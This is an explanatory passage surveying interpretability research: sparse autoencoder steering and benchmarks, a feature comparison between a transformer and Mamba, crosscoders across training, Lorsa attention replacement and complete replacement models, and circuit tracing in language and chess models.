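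Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a "partial rebuttal". They labelled features using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active on most posts tagged "baseball", and on few others, gets that label. They kept the 50 best matches, tuned the steering strength separately for each and tested them on Gemma-2-9B. On several sites, the features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, so the paper's subtitle, "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines", suggests more of a reversal than the results show.

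The two results are compatible. AxBench drew its concepts from the whole list of labelled features, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that fitted a label well and passed a rough test of their effect on the output. When they used 100 random features with the original labels, their scores were similar to AxBench's. Some features evidently steer well, but someone looking for a feature to steer a particular concept may not find one.

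Neither paper tested *Llama Scope*, though Jørgensen and Hansen cite it. Its features may steer better or worse than Gemma Scope's. Zhengfu He's work mainly uses features to explain what a model computes, rather than to steer it. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products. For example, if strengthening a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the feature's label is probably right.

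Comparing the quality of SAEs is also hard. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its tests. At some settings, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs were trained. In a comparison of four similar SAEs, with three training runs of each, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the SAEs from chance variation. Four of the seven measured only reconstruction. The most reliable of the others used 113 datasets instead of the usual 5, so better tests seem possible. For now, small reported improvements in SAE design deserve some suspicion.

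### Comparing a transformer with Mamba

Dictionaries can also be used to compare models. The universality hypothesis is that different networks tend to arrive at similar solutions. If instead every model had its own features and circuits, a complete explanation of one would help little in understanding the next. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tested the hypothesis on models with different architectures. Junxuan Wang is the first author and Zhengfu He the sixth of seven. The final version appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

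Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba reads text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a state that it updates at each step. Both models were trained on the same texts and use the same tokenizer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba.

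They then ran both models on a million tokens and recorded when each feature was active. For every Pythia feature i, they looked for the Mamba feature j whose activity matched it best:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ correlation(vᵢ, uⱼ)

Here vᵢ and uⱼ are the lists of the two features' strengths over all the tokens. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The average was 0.74, which is hard to judge without knowing how well features match when the architecture stays the same. The team therefore ran two more comparisons:

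| Pythia compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | architecture, training run and SAEs | 0.74 |
| Pythia from a different random start | training run and SAEs | 0.76 |
| the same Pythia | SAEs only | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. Comparing neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity, so SAEs were essential to the comparison. The matches also followed the order of the layers. For instance, a feature in layer 5 of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 10 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

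The comparison slightly favours Mamba because its 24 dictionaries provide twice as many candidate matches as Pythia's 12. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

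In the last row of the table, two sets of SAEs trained on the same model reached an average of only 0.81, so the contents of SAE dictionaries, including those in *Llama Scope*, depend partly on chance. Researchers can still use a dictionary as a common language if they all use the same release, but it isn't the only possible vocabulary for the model.

Wang and colleagues also examined how Mamba, which has no attention heads, does induction, as in the "WebM" example. They used path patching to find the circuit, replacing activations only along selected routes through the network. Path patching is related to the method that He's Othello paper had tried to avoid.

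The running state in layer 17 mattered most. A convolution, a small component that mixes each token with the few before it, combines "Web" and "M" and writes them into the state, where the second "Web" can retrieve them. The basic procedure is therefore the same as in a transformer, which also links "M" to the preceding "Web" before copying it. However, Mamba stores the pair one token after "M", although nothing in its design requires the delay. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" motif and don't know why it occurs. They also saw early signs of it in the "John and Mary" task. They compared the circuits qualitatively and did not measure how similar the two are.

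### Following features through training

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with earlier versions of itself to find out when features form. The paper was published at ICLR 2026, with Xuyang Ge as first author and Zhengfu He as fifth of six. The team chose the Pythia models because their developers saved 154 snapshots during training. It used 32 of them, for a model with 160 million parameters and another with 6.9 billion.

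Training a separate SAE for each snapshot would produce 32 unrelated lists of features. The team instead used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on all the snapshots. Its encoder reads the activations a_θ from every snapshot θ and calculates a single set of strengths f:

f = σ(Σ_θ E_θ a_θ + b)

E_θ is the part of the encoder that reads snapshot θ, b is a constant, and σ sets weak values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs each snapshot's activation from these shared strengths, but with that snapshot's own directions:

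a_θ ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,θ

(Each snapshot also adds a constant, which is omitted here.) Feature i therefore keeps its number throughout training, while its direction can turn, grow or shrink. If the model hasn't learned the feature by a given snapshot, a non-zero direction would only add error and increase the sparsity penalty, so training pushes its length towards zero. This length therefore indicates how far the feature has developed.

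Ge and colleagues checked this by using simple classifiers to detect each feature from one snapshot's activations. The classifier's error tended to be smaller when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoders also reconstructed each snapshot about as well as SAEs trained on that snapshot alone.

Most features fell into two groups. Some were already present in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128 of 143,000, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, and most of them lasted once they had formed. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was also almost at right angles to its direction afterwards.

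The model's predictions improve rapidly before step 1,000, while few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that it first learns simple statistics (how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which). In this period, its predictions came close to the real frequencies, and its error came close to the lowest achievable with these statistics alone. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the later one the feature learning phase.

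Features that appeared later in training tended to be more complex. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction depends on knowing which token came before. The general trend is weaker, with a correlation of 0.31 between the complexity of 100 features, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4, and the time at which they peaked.

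The team also linked features to the model's performance. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is", the model has to match the verb to "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of features disrupted the task, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. Removing the top features also damaged performance on the "John and Mary" task, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so they don't account for the whole mechanism.

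The two phases also appeared in two more Pythia models with different random starts and in a copy of GPT-2 trained at Stanford. Other open models lacked snapshots early enough for the test. Findings about individual features need more caution, because a crosscoder sometimes splits one feature into several that cover different periods of training. In the largest dictionary, three features all responded to long repeated passages, each in a different period. Larger dictionaries produced more such splits. One feature may therefore seem to disappear and another to emerge when a single feature is gradually changing. Ge and colleagues found this splitting mainly among features that are active very often.

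### The Llamascopium library

OpenMOSS's code for these projects is in one software package, first published as *Language-Model-SAEs* and now called *Llamascopium*. It trains SAEs, crosscoders and several other kinds of sparse dictionary, spreads the work over many processors and displays the features in a web browser. It can load dictionaries from elsewhere, including Google's Gemma Scope 2, and convert its own SAEs to the format of SAELens, another widely used package. It also supports Huawei's Ascend chips as an alternative to graphics processors.

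The package draws heavily on SAELens for its design and relies on TransformerLens, an existing tool for reading and changing a model's activations. Its citation lists Zhengfu He last of eight contributors, after Xuyang Ge, Wentao Shu, Junxuan Wang, Guancheng Zhou, Jiaxing Wu, Fukang Zhu and Lingjie Chen.

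## Replacing attention layers to trace complete circuits

Transcoders can replace a model's MLP layers, but they leave its attention layers unchanged. In *Circuit Tracing*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later MLP layers as well as their own. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how much one feature contributed to another. The method keeps the model's own attention and holds the attention weights constant, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

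For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". According to Kamath and colleagues, the original graph for this prompt had a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". The graph showed that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another. They write that for many prompts this omission makes the graph useless.

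Zhengfu He's Othello paper had already broken down individual attention scores by feature pair. But these scores are hard to interpret because of attention superposition, in which one head may do several jobs or only part of one.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, from April 2025, replaces the attention layer too. Zhengfu He and Junxuan Wang are its equal first authors, and ICLR 2026 accepted it. The replacement, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), breaks attention heads into simpler parts, much as an SAE breaks down activations. It has thousands of very simple heads, and only a few are active for any token.

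A Lorsa head calculates its attention weights like an ordinary head. The difference lies in what it copies. An ordinary head in Llama-3.1-8B copies 128 numbers from each token, while a Lorsa head copies only one:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, w is the direction that the head reads, Aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, and zᵢ is the head's strength at token i. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and reads the values 3, 0.5 and −1. Its strength is 2.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 2.1, nearly all of it from the first token. He, Wang and their co-authors call these per-token contributions the head's z pattern.

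The layer then keeps the K heads with the largest strengths, multiplies each strength by that head's single output direction and adds up the results. Training pushes this sum towards the output of the original attention layer for the same text. The team trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, with up to 800 million tokens for each:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
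| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Ideally, a single direction would also determine where each head attends. Performance dropped when the team tried to shrink this part of the head, so they kept it at its original size and let groups of 64 or 128 heads share it to save parameters. All heads in a group therefore have the same attention weights and differ only in what they read and write. He, Wang and colleagues call this a significant limitation because they doubt that such heads can be understood independently.

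### What the Lorsa heads do

In Pythia, Lorsa recovered several kinds of head that earlier researchers had found in ordinary models, including induction heads, name movers (which copy the right name in the "John and Mary" task), successor heads (which go from one number to the next) and copy suppression heads (which make a repetition less likely). Some heads mostly attend to the first token of the text, a known pattern called an attention sink.

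The Lorsa versions are often narrower. One induction head is active only for the word "you" and attends to an earlier "you" that followed the same word, such as "thank" or "with". Its function is split almost equally between two of the original heads. About 25% of the Lorsa heads are similarly spread across several original heads. This is much stronger evidence for attention superposition than the single feature in the Othello paper.

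In Llama-3.1-8B, the team found a family of heads for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads bring the first number to the last position:

- one for numbers from 27 to 43
- one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6
- one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8

The last two overlap only at 6, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. Three more heads identify 62 the same way. Other heads attend to the keywords of a topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in the sentence. He, Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the topic available for choosing later words, but they did not test this.

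The team compared Lorsa with SAEs using automated interpretability, in which a language model tries to describe what a head or feature does and is scored on the description. In 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, significantly lower in 3, and tied in 15. With this many comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance, so the two methods are roughly equal on this test.

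More than half of the Lorsa heads were never active. Lorsa's errors also correlated with those of SAEs trained on the same layers, so both methods may be missing the same part of the computation. The team looked for Lorsa heads in different layers that work together, as the two steps of induction do, but early attempts failed.

### Dead features and Active Subspace Initialization

The unused heads resemble a known problem with SAEs trained on attention outputs, which have many dead features, meaning features that are never active over a long text. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Junxuan Wang is the first author and Zhengfu He is the fourth of five.

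They found that attention layers write into a surprisingly small part of the residual stream. Their main measure, effective rank, starts from the singular values σₖ, which indicate how much the activations vary along each of their main directions:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ

If activations vary equally along two directions, the effective rank is 2. If 90% of the variation is along one direction and 10% along the other, it is about 1.4. The effective rank of attention outputs was around 60% of the full number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of its effect on the model's predictions, while MLP outputs required 95.3%.

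This low rank may explain the dead features. The features in a new dictionary normally start out random, so many of them point mostly in directions where attention outputs hardly vary. Such features get low scores, and because Top-K training adjusts only the features it selects, they may never improve. In the original *Llama Scope* dictionaries, the activations with the lowest effective rank also had the most dead features. Wang and colleagues call the low rank a key cause but say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

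Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, removes the useless part of each random direction before training:

D ← D V Vᵀ

D contains the dictionary's directions, and V contains the main directions of the activations. For example, if activations vary only in the first two of three dimensions, a random direction (1, 2, 5) becomes (1, 2, 0). The encoder starts with the same directions.

The new starting directions and SparseAdam together cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of about a million features for attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B. SparseAdam is a training algorithm that leaves inactive features unchanged instead of continuing to adjust them based on old information. The new starting directions alone improved reconstruction but left many features dead at this size. For Lorsa, the team also copied the initial query and key weights, which determine the attention weights,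 from the original heads. This sharply reduced the number of unused heads and improved reconstruction.

### Complete replacement models

Having fewer wasted heads made Lorsa more practical for whole models. On 12 February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models (CRMs) in the paper *Bridging the Attention Gap*. A CRM replaces a language model's MLP layers with transcoders and its attention layers with Lorsa. It is called complete because it covers both kinds of layer, but the replacements still make errors.

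The two parts fit together because a Lorsa head's strength is a weighted sum once its attention weights are fixed. If feature k has strength aₖ and direction dₖ at token j, it contributes

Aᵢⱼ · aₖ · (w · dₖ)

to the head's strength at token i. The head then writes along one direction, which later transcoder features and Lorsa heads can read. A Lorsa head can therefore be a node in an attribution graph, just like a transcoder feature.

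OpenMOSS released such a set of replacements, *Llama Scope 2*, in April 2026. Despite its name, it is for Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's page for one layer, *24-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, lists about 16,000 Lorsa heads, eight times the width of the model's residual stream. Of these, 64 are active per token. Anyone can generate a graph for their own prompt on Neuronpedia.

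Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced the release with a graph of a well-known example, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Reaching the answer, Austin, takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Readers trace the graph backwards from "Austin", through circles for transcoder features, which work at a single token, and triangles for Lorsa heads, which mark where information moved from one token to another. With transcoders alone, the graph could show an edge from a feature at "Dallas" to one at the end of the prompt, but not which head carried the information or why.

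To find out why a Lorsa head attended to a token, one selects its triangle. As Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes, the page then lists the largest contributions to the attention score, both from pairs of features and from single features. The numbers and labels in this example are invented:

| Feature at the last word | With "Texas" at "Dallas" | With "city" at "Dallas" | Total |
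|---|---|---|---|
| "a capital comes next" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| "end of a clause" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The pair "a capital comes next" and "Texas" contributes most. "End of a clause" takes part in two pairs but makes no difference overall.

Such a list explains the attention of a Lorsa head, which may differ from that of the original heads. He, Wang and colleagues found that Lorsa did not simply learn to copy the original attention patterns. To learn why Qwen itself attended to "Dallas", a researcher would still need to check the explanation by changing the features in the original model.

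### Anthropic's way of tracing attention

Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original heads. They train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, then use the features to split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge. This calculation would be very hard without features at every layer, because information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between.

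| Method | MLP layers | Attention layers | Why a head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Tracing* | cross-layer transcoders | original, with fixed weights | not explained |
| Kamath and colleagues | original | original | feature pairs for the original heads |
| Complete replacement model | transcoders | Lorsa | feature pairs for the Lorsa heads |

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads combine two rules, one for attending to names in general and a more specific one for attending to names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from what these heads use to choose a token, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead suggested common names for aunts.

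In a second, less expected example, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others if it doesn't. The model does not seem to recall the colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded to correct and incorrect sums.

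Kamath and colleagues had also tried replacing attention layers, using a method related to Lorsa, but decided against it because errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs. This is a serious concern for CRMs, which replace every attention and MLP layer, although the experiments did not involve Lorsa itself. Anthropic's choice also has a drawback, because the original MLP layers are not linear and the edges that pass through them may hold only for one particular prompt.

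*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents a third approach, training the model further until its attention becomes sparse. The attention layers then don't need to be replaced, but the explanation applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

### Circuits in a chess transformer

In the most detailed published example of the combined method, first author Rui Lin and colleagues applied transcoders and Lorsa to a version of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level even without searching through future moves. The paper does not specify what Zhengfu He contributed.

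The model represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. For every candidate move, the team built a "reasoning pathway", a graph of the features that most affect the move's probability. They removed one feature at a time and measured how the probability and the later features changed.

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The model gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, and gives 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. The study traces three parts of this decision:

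- **The bishop.** Three Lorsa heads in different layers carry the information that White's bishop on d3 covers h7. Blocking their attention from h7 to d3 lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.75% to 23.35%.
- **The rook.** Another Lorsa head marks squares that Black's rook defends, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.32%.
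- **The pawn.** Taking White's own pawn on g2 off the board raised the probability to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects a white pawn on that square raised it to 90.6%.

The first two results make good chess sense. For the third, Lin and colleagues suggest that the model gives too much weight to defense and therefore misses an immediate win. The pawn feature clearly matters, but this explanation is less certain, because the interventions meant to confirm it changed the probabilities by only two to four percentage points.

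Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the model's top two moves over many positions. Of the 100 most important features for each move, about 13 were shared on average, and about 3 when the model was confident. Removing a feature affected later features in the same pathway far more than those in the other pathway. They conclude that the model evaluates moves largely in parallel. In later layers, the important features are concentrated on the squares where a move starts and ends. The model's design encourages this, since it calculates each move's score from those two squares.

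The team understands some features well. When the rook feature was active, it was on a defended square in 99.3% of the cases the team checked, though it was active on only 23.8% of all such squares. Several features for more complex tactics matched their descriptions only about 70% of the time. Language models could not reliably label the features, so interpreting them depends largely on people who know chess.

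### Neurons as an alternative and the gaps in the graphs

Building a CRM means training two sparse networks for every block of a model. Two papers question whether the transcoders are worth training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that circuits made of the model's own MLP neurons are as sparse as transcoder circuits, and neurons need no extra training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, part of the training only reproduces what was already in the model.

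The second paper also distinguishes reconstruction, which measures how closely a transcoder matches the output of one layer, from replacement, which measures how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's once the transcoders are in place. Good reconstruction does not guarantee good replacement, because small errors in early layers change what later layers receive. Replacement is the more relevant test for CRMs, since the aim is a model that can explain a behaviour on its own.

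Both objections concern MLP layers, so they don't weaken the case for Lorsa, and a circuit could combine Lorsa heads with ordinary neurons. But a sparse circuit is of limited use if nobody can tell what its parts do, and the chess study offers some support for transcoders on this point. Three chess players rated the consistency of each unit's activations from 1 to 5, without knowing whether the unit was a transcoder feature or a neuron. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa heads 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The gap between transcoder features and neurons is large, but it comes from three raters and one chess model, and neurons in language models may score higher.

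Graphs that explain attention still have gaps. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year World War II ended and gave it three dates to choose from. They found heads that attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there, which they checked by strengthening and weakening the feature. They could only partly trace how the model computes this feature, because error nodes, which stand for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct, hid the inputs from other tokens. They call their method "somewhat brute force" but plan to invest in it further.

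CRM graphs may have similar gaps, since transcoders and Lorsa make errors too. OpenMOSS's public graphs are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and each covers a single prompt.
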